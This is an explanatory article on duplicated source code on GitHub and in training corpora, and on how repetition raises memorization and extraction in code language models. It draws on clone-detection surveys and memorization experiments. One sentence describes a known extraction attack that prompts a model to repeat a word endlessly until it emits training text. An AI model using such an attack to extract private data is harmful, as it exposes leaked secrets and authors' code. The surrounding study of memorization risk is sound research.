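# Duplicate code in training data and what code models memorize

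## What counts as a copy and what counts as memorization

Duplicate code in training data is source code that occurs more than once in the text a language model learns from. Most of that code comes from public repositories, which are project folders that programmers publish on sites such as GitHub. Programmers often copy whole projects, paste libraries into their own, reuse snippets from tutorials and put the same license text at the top of many files. A model trained on this material can later reproduce parts of it. Reproducing a standard license is harmless, but reproducing a password left in a file, a function with a known security flaw, or code whose license requires users to credit the author can cause harm.

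Model developers try to remove duplicates before training, partly to save computation and partly because repetition makes memorization more likely. Neither "copy" nor "memorization" has a single agreed definition. How far developers succeed depends on what they treat as a copy, and any measurement of the result depends on what the researchers measuring it count as memorization.

### Four types of code clone

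Software engineers studied copied code long before language models existed, mainly because anyone who fixes a bug in one copy has to find all the others. They call a piece of code that is the same as, or similar to, another piece a code clone. Roy and Cordy (2007), in *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research*, set out four types, which recent work such as *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) still uses. A five-line Python function that adds up a list of prices is enough to show them:

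```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        result += p
    return result
```

A type-1 clone differs only in layout and comments:

```python
def total( prices ):
    result = 0   # nothing counted yet

    for p in prices:
        result += p
    return result
```

A type-2 clone also differs in names, and may differ in literal values such as numbers:

```python
def add_up(weights):
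    acc = 0
    for w in weights:
        acc += w
    return acc
```

In a type-3 clone someone has added, removed or changed statements. Here one new line rounds the answer:

```python
def add_up(weights):
    acc = 0
    for w in weights:
        acc += w
    acc = round(acc, 2)
    return acc
```

A type-4 clone does the same job with different code, and its author may never have set eyes on the original:

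```python
def total(prices):
    return sum(prices)
```

The first two types are easy to identify. A program can discard comments and spacing, replace every name with one placeholder and every literal with another, and look for identical sequences in what remains. But code that matches in form can behave differently. If the type-2 version started from 100 instead of 0, it would still be a type-2 clone but would return a different sum.

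The other two types are loosely defined. Svajlenko and Roy (2020), in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking*, note that researchers disagree about how similar type-3 clones must be. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) adds that the usual definition doesn't limit the number of added or deleted statements, so there is no set boundary between type 3 and type 4. Roy and Cordy also report an experiment in which three experts disagreed about more than 60% of the clones a program had flagged.

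Detection tools also usually set a minimum match size of 6 to 15 lines or 30 to 100 tokens (a token is a word, symbol or fragment of a word), because very short matches are mostly accidental. The function above has about twenty tokens, so most tools would ignore all its copies.

### Forks, pasted libraries and blobs

Programmers also copy whole projects. A fork is a repository that begins as a copy of another. GitHub records the link when a programmer clicks its fork button, and many studies rely on that record, but *Forking Without Clicking* (Pietri, Rousseau and Zacchiroli, 2020) shows that it misses some forks. Several copies of the full history of the Linux kernel are on GitHub with no recorded link to the main Linux repository there, because kernel developers make their copies with Git's own clone command. The paper proposes comparing contents instead. It counts two repositories as forks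 if their histories share a commit (a saved snapshot of the project) or, more loosely, if their complete folder trees were identical at some point. One shared subfolder is not enough, because two unrelated projects that embed the same library would then count as forks of each other.

Dropping every fork from a dataset doesn't remove those embedded libraries, which are a separate source of duplicates. A package manager tracks the name and version of a library that a project declares as a dependency, but not of one whose files developers have copied into their own repository, a practice known as vendoring. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) found that even vendored copies record their origin only 10% of the time. The paper cites the Point Cloud Library, which contained code copied from the compression library zlib that missed a security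 patch and stayed vulnerable for nearly nine years. A flaw that remains in a copy after the original has been fixed is called an orphan vulnerability.

He and colleagues find copies by looking for identical blobs. Git, the version control system behind most public repositories, stores the exact content of each version of a file as a blob and labels it with a hash, a fixed-length string computed from that content. In an example from Git's documentation, a file containing the text "version 1" gets a hash that begins 83baae. Changing the 1 to a 2 creates a second blob, whose hash begins 1f7a7a. The hash function scrambles its whole input, so comparing the two hashes doesn't show how similar the files are. The hash doesn't depend on the file's name, and O'Reilly's *Basic Git Concepts* explains that files with the same content share one blob even when they are in different folders.

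Comparing hashes takes little enough compute to work across billions of files, but any change to a file changes its hash. If someone updates the year in a license header or fixes a typo in a comment, the result is a new blob, although the file is still a type-1 clone of the old one, and a method that looks only for identical blobs keeps both.

### How a model learns a passage

A language model learns by predicting the next token. At each position in a training text, it assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that does follow. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives 0. After each batch of text, the training procedure shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

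One such shift seldom makes a passage close to certain, so some loss remains when the passage appears again, and another shift reduces it. Training on other text in between can undo part of the gain, but a passage with many copies produces many shifts in the same direction. The copies need not be identical, since two versions of a function that differ in one comment still agree on nearly every other token.

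The probability of generating a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a small increase in each token's probability makes a long passage much more likely. If a model gives each of fifty tokens a probability of 0.9, it will produce the full sequence about once in 200 attempts. At 0.99 per token, it will do so about 60% of the time.

### Verbatim, near-verbatim and counterfactual memorization

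The most widely used test of memorization comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The test splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix. The suffix is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model, given the *k* tokens that precede it in the data, produces it exactly under greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. Extracting a suffix this way shows that the model has memorized it verbatim. The paper used suffixes of 50 tokens, or about 25 words.

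Renaming one variable is enough to fail this test, so other researchers accept near-verbatim matches. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) counts text as a match if its BLEU score, which measures the overlap in short runs of tokens from 0 to 1, is at least 0.75. (The paper's main subject is functional memorization, which means reproducing a program's behavior in different text.) A looser rule catches more real copying, but also more programs that are alike only because they do similar things.

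Counterfactual memorization is meant to test whether a model reproduces a passage because it was trained on it. It compares a target model, trained on the passage, with a reference model trained on the same data without it. If only the target reproduces the passage, training on the passage explains the difference. Training a second large model for every passage is impractical, so Meeus and colleagues use an earlier checkpoint as the reference, a saved state of the same model from before it reached the data. For one set of Python functions, OLMo-3-32B completed 1.6% near-verbatim after training on them, but the earlier checkpoint had already completed 1.2%. A plain count of matches would have attributed the whole 1.6% to the later training. Meeus and colleagues suspect that the checkpoint had either already been trained on near-identical code or was completing predictable boilerplate.

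Duplicates make the counterfactual test hard to apply. Suppose a hundred repositories contain the same function. A reference model trained without one of these copies has still trained on the other ninety-nine and will probably reproduce the function just as well, so the test will show no memorization of the omitted copy. Testing whether the model memorized the function would require removing every copy, including near-duplicates, and researchers would first have to decide what counts as a copy.

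### Completing a prefix and extracting from any prompt

The prefix test is a demanding probe of what a model has stored, and running it requires access to the training data. The result depends on how much of the original the tester supplies. Carlini and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of the test sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. They deliberately overrepresented repeated text in their sample, so these rates don't apply to the training data as a whole.

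*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2023 definition that covers outsiders without the training data. Under this definition, a training example is extractable if an adversary with no access to the training set can construct any prompt that makes the model produce it. The prompt may be unrelated to the example. One known attack told a model to repeat the word "poem" forever, until it began to emit training text. Someone who doesn't have a passage's first lines may be unable to extract it, even if the model easily completes the passage from those lines.

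The two approaches also differ in what they compare the output with. The prefix test accepts only the continuation that follows the prompt in the chosen passage. Among sequences that occurred about 100 times in the data, Carlini and colleagues found that 15.8% of outputs matched that continuation, while 32.6% appeared, together with their prompts, somewhere in the training set. The prefix test seriously undercounts memorization in code because successive versions of a file often begin alike and then diverge. A model that completes version three with the text of version two fails the test even though it is repeating its training data.

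### Why a match alone is weak evidence

Cooper and colleagues argue that a match is weak evidence of memorization until one knows how often the same procedure produces matches on text the model never trained on. They gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, and of 5,000 comparable passages from entries dated after its training ended. When they asked for the next 10 tokens, the model reproduced them exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the others. Good prediction alone therefore accounts for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. When they asked for the next 50 tokens, the model reproduced them for 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the others, and the text of that one turned out to have been in the training data.

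Predictability is a problem as well as length, because a model will continue "I love you I love you" whether or not that string was in its data. The prompt can also contain the answer. When asked to repeat a Wikipedia passage word for word, an instruction-tuned version of the same model did so for 70.1% of training passages and 70.6% of new ones. That test is contrived, but Cooper and colleagues found the same problem in a published method that searches for a short prompt that elicits a famous quotation. The method worked for a line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it worked equally well for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The prompt it found for Brunson's remark contained several words from the remark.

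To address this, they use new text to set the threshold. They score each passage by the probability that the model gives it, and count a training passage as memorized only if it scores above nearly all the new passages. With 5,000 new passages and a tolerated error rate of 0.1%, a training passage must score above the fifth-highest new passage. For 10-token continuations, that required a probability above 0.95. For 50-token continuations, about nine in a million was enough, because almost no new text of that length scored that high.

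A model can memorize a passage and still rarely output it. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, based on a similar comparison with a later book by the same author, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues would reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that is both memorized and likely to be output.

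Some researchers have called extraction unreliable as evidence of memorization, since models sometimes complete text that was not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that those studies left near-duplicates of training text among the supposedly new passages. This is a good reply, and the same problem would make it difficult to repeat their tests, which used prose, on code. A file that first appears on GitHub after a model's training ended may be a copy of a ten-year-old file, so its date doesn't prove that the model never trained on the same code.

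### An import block, a license header and a table of numbers

Many Python files open with an import block, a few lines that load standard tools:

```python
import os
import sys
import json
import numpy as np
import pandas as pd
```

A model that writes the last three lines after the first two has passed a prefix test, and the lines certainly occur in its training data. But they are short, and convention determines most of their content, even the abbreviations. A reference model that had never trained on the file would very likely write them too, so the verbatim match is almost no evidence that the model memorized that file.

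The MIT license header runs to well over a hundred words of legal prose, and no model would produce that exact wording without having trained on it. Carlini and colleagues found open-source licenses among the sequences that models of every size they tested had memorized. This memorization can't be traced to a particular file, because the model could still reproduce the license unless every copy were removed from the training data. Only the copyright line, with its name and year, varies from project to project, so if a model fills in the right name from the license text alone, its output reveals something about a specific source.

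Suppose a company's shipping program contains a table matching ten depot codes to ten arbitrary three-digit surcharges. A model that had never trained on the table could not infer the surcharges from convention. Even with all the depot codes in the prompt, it would face 10³⁰ equally likely ways to fill in the table, so a complete match is strong evidence of memorization, although the table is shorter than the license. The tester still has to check that the surcharges were not in the prompt and that the table is as rare as it looks. Lookup tables for the CRC-32 checksum also look like random numbers, but they appear in zlib and in every project that has copied zlib into its own folders.

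## How much public code is copied: surveys of GitHub and its forks

Published estimates of the share of copied code on GitHub range from 7% to 94%, mainly because some researchers count files while others count blobs, functions or whole repositories. Researchers also treat forks differently.

For *DéjàVu*, Lopes, Máj and colleagues (2017) downloaded about 4.5 million GitHub projects written in Java, C/C++, Python or JavaScript, leaving out every repository that GitHub's records listed as a fork. The projects contained 428 million source files, of which only 85 million were distinct.

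The paper's abstract gives the share of copies as 70%, and later work repeats that figure, including *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (Hernández López, Chen and colleagues, 2024). But only 85 million of the 428 million files are distinct, so the other 343 million, or 80%, are copies. An unweighted average of the percentages for the four languages is about 70%, although the JavaScript collection is more than three times the size of any other.

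The breakdown below uses the counts in *Analyzing Large Code Repositories* (Máj, 2023), a thesis that reprints the paper. Within each group of identical files, one file counts as the original and the rest as copies.

| Language | Files (millions) | Distinct files (millions) | Exact copies | Near-duplicates among the files left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 72.9 | 43.7 | 40% | 46% |
| C and C++ | 61.6 | 16.4 | 73% | 43% |
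| Python | 31.6 | 9.2 | 71% | 32% |
| JavaScript | 261.7 | 15.6 | 94% | 39% |
| All four | 427.8 | 84.9 | 80% | 42% |

After finding identical files by their hashes, Lopes and colleagues stripped the comments, spacing and punctuation from each file, counted how often each remaining word occurred, and hashed the list of counts. Reformatting a file or rewriting its comments doesn't change this second hash, but renaming a variable does. This step removed only 7 million more files. They then ran a clone detector called SourcererCC on the remaining 77 million, looking for pairs with at least 80% of their tokens in common. It found a match for 33 million of them, so about two in five files still had a near-duplicate after the removal of identical files and those that differed only in layout and comments.

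Very short files account for little of these totals, although the most common file in every language is the empty one, with about 2.2 million occurrences in Python alone. When the researchers left out files with fewer than 50 tokens, the share of exact copies fell only from 71% to 69% in Python and from 94% to 93% in JavaScript.

Choosing popular projects avoids copied files better in some languages than in others. Among the 10,000 projects with the most stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), 9% of Java files were copies, compared with 28% in Python, 41% in C and C++, and 44% in JavaScript.

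### Packages, frameworks and templates

Much of the JavaScript total comes from vendored libraries. Many JavaScript projects use a package manager called npm, which downloads libraries and their dependencies into a folder named node_modules. Developers can recreate this folder at any time, so GitHub recommends leaving it out of the repository. But according to a blog summary of *DéjàVu*, npm's official advice before 2015 was to include it. Only 6% of the JavaScript projects did so, yet they contained almost 70% of all the JavaScript files. The median number of different packages, counting nested ones, was 63, and the maximum was 1,261.

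The npm packages explain the size of the JavaScript collection better than the rate of copying. Máj, who did most of the JavaScript analysis, reports that 89% of the files were still duplicates after he removed the packages. Many of these duplicates also came from libraries. In a sample of 80 heavily copied files from outside npm, 43 were versions or parts of jQuery, a library for web pages.

The most copied code in the other languages comes from different projects. Lopes and colleagues traced the origins of 80 heavily copied files in each language, spread over four size ranges. Two frameworks for building mobile apps, ActionBarSherlock and Cordova, dominated the Java sample, while the C and C++ sample came mostly from the Boost libraries and the font library FreeType. Some libraries are copied as part of others. Cordova, for example, includes the source of the networking library OkHttp.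 None of the 320 files came from tutorials or the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, which the researchers had considered as possible sources of the small files.

License files don't appear in these rankings because the survey covered only source files. The word counts exclude all comments, including license headers.

Near-duplicates have a different origin, often a code generator. In a random sample of 20 pairs per language, 17 of the Python pairs were startup files that the web framework Django had generated for new projects. Tools had also generated 12 of the Java pairs and 14 of the JavaScript pairs. C and C++ were the only languages in which programmers had made most of the copies by hand, usually by adapting a file to a different setup. The samples are small, but the result makes sense because a generator that writes the same starter file with a new project name each time produces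 files that are almost identical but have different hashes.

Whole projects can also be copies, even when recorded forks are excluded. In 31% of the JavaScript projects and 9% of the Java projects, at least 80% of the files also occurred in some other project. The most copied JavaScript project was a "Hello World" template for the app framework PhoneGap, which appeared intact in 1,746 others. In C++, several dozen students had each uploaded the same homework template.

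The number of copies per file varies widely. Most groups of matching Java files have only two or three members, and groups of more than a hundred are rare, but the largest are enormous. A figure such as 80% therefore gives little idea of how often a model would train on any particular file. It would train two or three times on most files that have copies, but possibly thousands of times on a file from a popular library or template.

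Crawls made for training language models also contain many duplicates. For the first version of The Stack, a public dataset of source code, Kocetkov and colleagues downloaded 51.76 billion files, of which 5.28 billion were unique, so about 90% were redundant. That share is higher than in *DéjàVu*, but the earlier survey left out recorded forks and covered only four languages, so the difference isn't evidence that copying had increased.

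### Counting forks

GitHub's records miss some forks, and Pietri and colleagues measured how many by applying three definitions to 41.4 million non-empty GitHub repositories:

| Two repositories are forks if | Repositories with at least one fork relation | Share of all repositories |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub recorded one as a fork of the other | 18.5 million | 44.7% |
| Their histories share a commit | 20.1 million | 48.4% |
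| Their complete folder trees were identical at some point | 25.3 million | 61.1% |

These counts include the original repositories as well as their forks. A researcher who relied on GitHub's records would overlook between 1.6 million and 6.8 million repositories, which is 3.8% to 16% of all repositories in the study and 8% to 27% of the forks.

The upper figure may be too high. Comparing folder trees is useful when collaborators use different version control systems, since their commits won't match even if their files do. But two strangers who each start a project by saving the same unedited template will also have identical folder trees, and few people would call their projects forks of each other. Pietri and colleagues don't say which definition is best.

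Grouping forks by shared history can also put unrelated projects in the same family. Suppose a programmer merges the histories of two such projects, A and C, into a new repository, B. B now shares commits with both, although A and C have none in common. If all repositories linked by a chain of shared commits count as one family, which the paper calls a fork network, then A and C end up in the same one. Links like these add up. The largest network based on shared commits was 17 times the size of the largest one in GitHub's records, and the largest based on folder trees was 157 times the size. Keeping only one repository from each network would risk discarding unrelated projects.

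As an alternative, the researchers looked for cliques, groups in which every repository shares history directly with every other. When they assigned each repository to its largest clique, the giant groups disappeared, and the range of group sizes came close to that in GitHub's own records.

### Why only 7% of blobs have copies

World of Code, a research collection that covers nearly all public Git repositories on GitHub and other sites, also merges forks by their shared commits. An algorithm finds closely connected groups of repositories and treats each group as one project. A fork that has developed separately for long enough can count as its own project, and any files it still shares with its parent then count as copies.

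Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024), in *Beyond Dependencies*, used this collection to study copying across 108 million merged projects and 15.7 billion blobs. For each blob, they identified the project that committed it first, then counted one copy for each project that committed it later. They found 23.9 billion copies. About 80% of projects contained at least one blob that had appeared earlier in another project, but only 6.9% of blobs had been copied. They report that copied blobs went to an average of 24 other projects, although their totals give an average of 22.

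The figures of 7% of blobs and 80% of files can both be right, for two reasons. First, fifty versions of one file count as fifty blobs, most of which nobody else will ever copy. Second, each blob counts once in the 6.9% figure, however many copies it has. Suppose there are 100 blobs, and programmers copy 7 of them into 22 other projects each. Only 7% of the blobs have copies, but the projects now contain 254 files, of which 154, or 61%, are copies. The same calculation on the full World of Code totals gives 60%, which is still lower than the 80% in *DéjàVu*, probably in part because World of Code includes old versions and counts a blob only once per project, even if it appears in several folders.

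The choice of unit can reverse the ranking of languages. JavaScript had by far the largest share of copied files in *DéjàVu*, but in World of Code only 5.5% of JavaScript blobs reached another project within two years, compared with 15.2% for C and 18.5% for Perl. Both results make sense if JavaScript developers copy a fairly small set of package files into a very large number of projects. Jahanshahi and colleagues also found that the share of JavaScript blobs with copies began to fall faster around 2010, when npm appeared. They present this as an illustration and haven't established that npm was the cause. If it was, npm reduced the variety of files that people copied by hand, while committed node_modules folders multiplied the copies of npm packages.

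The World of Code figures are a lower bound on copying, because a copied file counts as new if a programmer edits it before first committing it.

Copied files often originate in obscure projects. About 1% of projects were big, meaning they had more than 100 commits and at least 10 stars. These were the source of 32% of the copied blobs in the sample. Another 18% came from projects with no stars and fewer than 10 commits, and the rest from projects in between. Even among the blobs that big projects copied, 47% came from smaller projects. A training set limited to popular repositories would therefore still include plenty of code that originated elsewhere.

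*The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2023) describes a public archive that stores identical files only once. By February 2023 it held over 14 billion distinct files from more than 210 million sources.

### Copied functions in different files

A survey of whole files can't detect a function pasted into an otherwise original file. In *On the Nature of Code Cloning in Open-Source Java Projects*, Golubev and Bryksin (2021) looked for copied methods (Java's term for functions) in 23,378 Java projects with at least 50 stars. They excluded methods with fewer than 19 tokens, about 70% of the total, and searched for matches among the remaining 11.8 million, mainly using a similarity threshold of 75%. Of these methods, 35.4% had no match, 31.9% had matches only within their own project, and 32.7% had at least one match in another project.

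Deleting duplicate files would remove very little of the copying between projects. Golubev and Bryksin looked at pairs of exactly matching methods in projects with no known connection through forks or a shared owner. Only 2.3% of these pairs came from matching files. The others came from files that differed elsewhere, so exact deduplication would keep both files, and near-deduplication would remove one only if the rest of their contents were similar enough.

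Comparing hashes also missed some matching files. Of the files that had the same code as a file in an unconnected project, 31.5% had a different hash because of small differences in spacing or comments. In *DéjàVu*, ignoring such differences reduced the number of distinct files by only 9%. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of the files matched between projects and the second is a share of all files left after identical copies were removed.

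Copies of functions are as unevenly distributed as copies of files. More than half of the methods with a match in an unconnected project had five matches or fewer, while a few had as many as 17,000. The researchers inspected 50 methods with more than 10,000 matches each. Most were in files labeled in their headers as program-generated, and the others were routine methods that test whether two objects are equal. Only 3% to 4% of the matches for the generated methods were exact, so a search for identical functions would miss nearly all of these matches.

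Copying from Stack Overflow also shows up at this level. Hernández López and colleagues cite a study by Yang and colleagues that compared 290 million function definitions on GitHub with 1.9 million Python snippets from Stack Overflow and found strong evidence of copying. The 320 most-copied files contained no Stack Overflow material, which is consistent with this finding because a pasted snippet usually makes up only part of a file. The same paper cites Gharehyazie and colleagues, who found that most clones come from the same project, followed by projects in the same field and then projects in other fields.

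All these surveys cover code from before AI coding tools were in wide use. Golubev and Bryksin downloaded their projects in 2019, and the World of Code data end around 2022, so neither study can show whether AI-written code changed the rate of copying in 2025 and 2026. A newer survey that counted only copied blobs could miss code repeated by AI assistants. If a programmer asks an assistant for a function instead of copying a file that contains it, the result is a new blob, even if the assistant reproduces existing code almost word for word. The share of copied blobs could then fall while the amount of repeated code rose. A search for near-duplicate functions would be more likely to find the repetition, but it wouldn't show whether a person or a model had produced it.

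## How the number of copies affects memorization: experiments with known repetition

Most copied files on GitHub have only one or two duplicates, but a file from a popular library can have thousands. How much this difference affects a language model depends on how quickly memorization grows with the number of copies. Researchers first studied this by counting the copies already in training data. Later they inserted texts into the training data a chosen number of times, which is a much better test of whether copies cause memorization. Most of this work used prose, so applying the results to code takes some inference.

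### Counting the copies already in the data

Carlini and colleagues ran their prefix test on GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of books, web pages and other text. Roughly a tenth of the Pile is code from GitHub. Heavily repeated passages are too rare to show up in a modest random sample, so the researchers sorted passages into buckets by their number of exact copies, from 2 to about 900. One bucket held passages with 6 to 8 copies, and another held those with 724 to 861. For each passage length they tested, every bucket had 1,000 passages.

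The share of passages that the models completed word for word rose in line with the logarithm of the number of copies. On such a curve, going from 5 copies to 50 adds about as many percentage points as going from 50 to 500. In rare cases, the models completed passages that had only a few copies.

Some of those passages might have been easy to predict. To check, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, whose training data came from a different collection of web pages. It completed about 6% of the whole sample, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 got right were mostly number sequences, common phrases and repetitions of a few tokens.

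In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) counted the copies of every 100-character sequence in the training data, then generated a large amount of text from models without a prompt. They scaled the results to the amount of text the model had trained on. A sequence with ten copies in the training data appeared in the generated text about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one copy, rather than the ten times expected if models reproduced sequences in proportion to their copies. Even so, the models generated sequences from the training data far less often than those sequences occurred there.

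Carlini and colleagues found that each extra copy has less effect than the one before, while Kandpal and colleagues found that it has more, but the two studies measured different things. Carlini and colleagues' prefix test counts a passage as memorized once the right token is the most probable one at every step, and further copies make no difference after that. Kandpal and colleagues measured how often a passage appears in free generation. This frequency keeps rising as the passage's tokens become more probable, and small increases in their probabilities multiply over its length.

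Kandpal and colleagues used models trained on two web text datasets, OpenWebText and C4. Neither is a code dataset, and C4's makers had filtered code out. The paper notes that models trained on source code had also leaked training data, but that it was unclear whether duplication was the main reason.

### Removing the copies

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models on different versions of C4. The first was trained on the original, and the second on a version without near-duplicate documents. For the third, the researchers deleted repeated runs of 50 or more tokens, even when the surrounding documents differed. Each model then generated 100,000 samples without a prompt, and the researchers measured the share of tokens that belonged to a 50-token run copied exactly from the training data.

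| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass over the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated 50-token runs removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication reduced copying roughly tenfold, although the reduction was smaller after the second pass. Little text had to be deleted, since near-duplicates made up only 3% of C4's documents and repeated runs about 7% of its tokens. When Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from the first and third models, they found 1.43 million different 400-character training sequences in the first model's output and 68,000 in the third's, a 21-fold reduction.

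Carlini and colleagues tested the same models with prompts and found a smaller benefit. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, removing repeated runs cut the share memorized from 3.6% to 1.2%. For passages with more than about 100 copies, it didn't help. They suspect that the most repeated passages also had variants that the deduplication missed.

### What natural copies can't show

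These experiments are good evidence that duplicates as a group cause copying, because the three models differed mainly in their training data. But they don't show how much the tenth or hundredth copy of a passage adds. To measure that, researchers have to compare passages with different numbers of copies, and those passages also differ in content.

Carlini and colleagues found that more copies did not always lead to more memorization. T5, a family of models that learn to fill in blanks rather than continue a text, memorized at least 6.2% of the passages with 138 to 158 copies, but less than 5.1% of those with 159 to 196. The passages in the first group were mostly whitespace, which is easy to predict. The largest GPT-Neo model failed to complete some passages with thousands of copies, often because of a trivial difference in a few characters, and it completed some rare ones that were easy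 to guess.

The problem is probably worse in code, because the most copied Java methods on GitHub are mainly program-generated code and routine equality tests, much of which a model could predict from similar methods. A method with 10,000 copies is therefore likely to be more predictable than one with two, so comparing them can't separate the effect of repetition from that of predictability. The same caution applies to the correlation between copying and memorization in CodeParrot, a model trained on Python code.

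Copies that occur naturally in training data are also hard to count. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) looked for fuzzy duplicates, which are passages that repeat another passage with some tokens changed. It sampled 2,000 passages of 100 tokens from the Pile, each with between 32 and 1,024 exact copies. Almost 30% of the sampled passages had at least one fuzzy duplicate with no more than four tokens changed. Of the passages with 32 exact copies, 10% also had more than 32 fuzzy duplicates. These figures are lower bounds because the search missed fuzzy duplicates that occurred only once.

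A passage that Carlini and colleagues placed in the bucket for 32 copies may therefore have had more than 60 versions in the data. If fuzzy duplicates also contribute to memorization, studies that count only exact copies overestimate the effect of those copies.

### Planting texts at random

Random assignment avoids most of these problems. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted texts into a collection of English web pages and trained models on it from scratch. The texts included book passages, biographies and questions from standard tests. They randomly chose whether each text would occur 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so the heavily copied texts were no simpler, on average, than the others. They also searched the web pages for text matching what they planned to insert, and removed 7,540 documents.

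One of their tests compares texts they inserted with similar texts they left out. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen inserted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen omitted one, so a model that had memorized nothing would score about 50%. The results below are for their largest model, which had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies inserted | Passages from little-known books | Biographies | Test questions |
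|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% | 53% |
| 4 | 56% | 65% | 63% |
| 16 | 73% | 90% | 86% |
| 64 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Because the number of copies was chosen at random, we can attribute the rise down each column to the copies. Sixteen copies of a biography produced clearer signs of memorization than sixteen copies of a book passage, possibly because the biographies all followed one template, so the model had to learn only the details.

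Repeated copies can lower a model's loss on a text without making the model able to reproduce it. For Wikipedia passages in a model trained on less data, the loss was measurably lower after 4 copies, but a difference in word-for-word reproduction appeared only at 16. The 8-billion-parameter models also memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter ones at the same number of copies, so there is no fixed number below which a text is safe from memorization.

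### Copies relative to the size of the corpus

Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts, with the same numbers of copies, into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. In nearly every test, adding copies increased memorization less in the larger corpus. Sixteen copies in 500 billion tokens amount to 3.2 per 100 billion, so each text made up a smaller share of the training data. More unrelated text also separated the copies, which gave the model more chance to forget them.

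Forgetting had a large effect in a separate set of runs. The finished model hadn't memorized the texts when the researchers inserted them only during the first quarter of training. Inserting them only during the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading the copies throughout. The number of copies in a dataset can therefore be a poor guide to memorization if the developer doesn't train on the data in random order. If most of the code comes at the end, for example, each copy will probably increase memorization more.

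Besides deduplication, Wei and colleagues recommend enlarging the corpus to dilute sensitive text. This should work for a password that occurs in one repository, because adding other repositories doesn't add copies of it. It would dilute a popular library much less. If a developer collects five times as many GitHub projects and finds five times as many copies of jQuery, the library's share of the corpus stays the same.

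None of the inserted texts were code. More copies should also increase memorization of code, because the training procedure is the same whatever the tokens represent, but the number of copies needed for a given level of memorization may well differ. Carlini and colleagues found both licenses and code snippets among the passages that GPT-Neo models of every size had memorized. This suggests that code isn't especially hard to memorize, but those snippets may also have had many copies.

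### How much an altered copy contributes

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) followed up their work on the Pile by measuring how much fuzzy duplicates contribute to memorization. They used a language model to write 200 passages of 100 tokens each and flipped a coin to decide whether to plant each one. They put each planted passage into one of 100 public-domain books, as one exact copy and nine altered copies. In each altered copy, they replaced a set number of randomly chosen tokens with others that fit the context. They then trained several existing models, mainly GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, for a single pass over the books, which contained 8.8 million tokens in total.

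To measure memorization, they tested how well a model's loss distinguished the planted passages from the ones they had left out. They also repeated the training with between one and ten exact copies, to find how many exact copies would give the same result as a mixture of exact and altered ones. In one run, an exact copy and nine copies with ten changed tokens had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies. The nine altered copies therefore did the work of 5.36 exact ones, or about 0.6 each. In general, if the mixture is equivalent to ν exact copies, the value of one altered copy is

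ρ = (ν − 1) / 9

The averages over five runs with GPT-Neo were as follows:

| Tokens changed out of 100 | Value of one altered copy (exact copy = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.08 |

According to the paper's abstract, a fuzzy duplicate can contribute as much as 0.8 times what an exact copy does to memorization. That figure is about right for copies with five changed tokens, but a copy with one changed token contributes more. The other models gave similar results. With ten changed tokens, the lowest value was 0.60, for Google's Gemma-2B.

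Copies with added tokens also kept most of their effect on memorization. A passage with a random token inserted between 20-token stretches still had 0.83 times the effect of an exact copy. A programmer who adds a few comments or log statements to a copied function makes a similar change.

Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Paraphrases written by three language models were worth only 0.13 to 0.34, and those that kept more of the original wording were worth more. Copies with 15 of their 100 tokens replaced by random ones were worth 0.43, even though many no longer made sense. If the same is true of code, clones with a few new names or changed statements will reinforce one another strongly, while semantic duplicates, which do the same job with different code, will do so only weakly.

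Models may memorize facts differently from wording. Wei and colleagues trained models on many paraphrases of each biography, and the models could still supply the personal details. When the prompt gave only a person's name, the larger model did better after many paraphrases than after many exact copies. A password in source code may be more like those details than like ordinary text. If programmers keep the same password while they edit the code around it, the variation might make the password easier to extract with an unfamiliar prompt.

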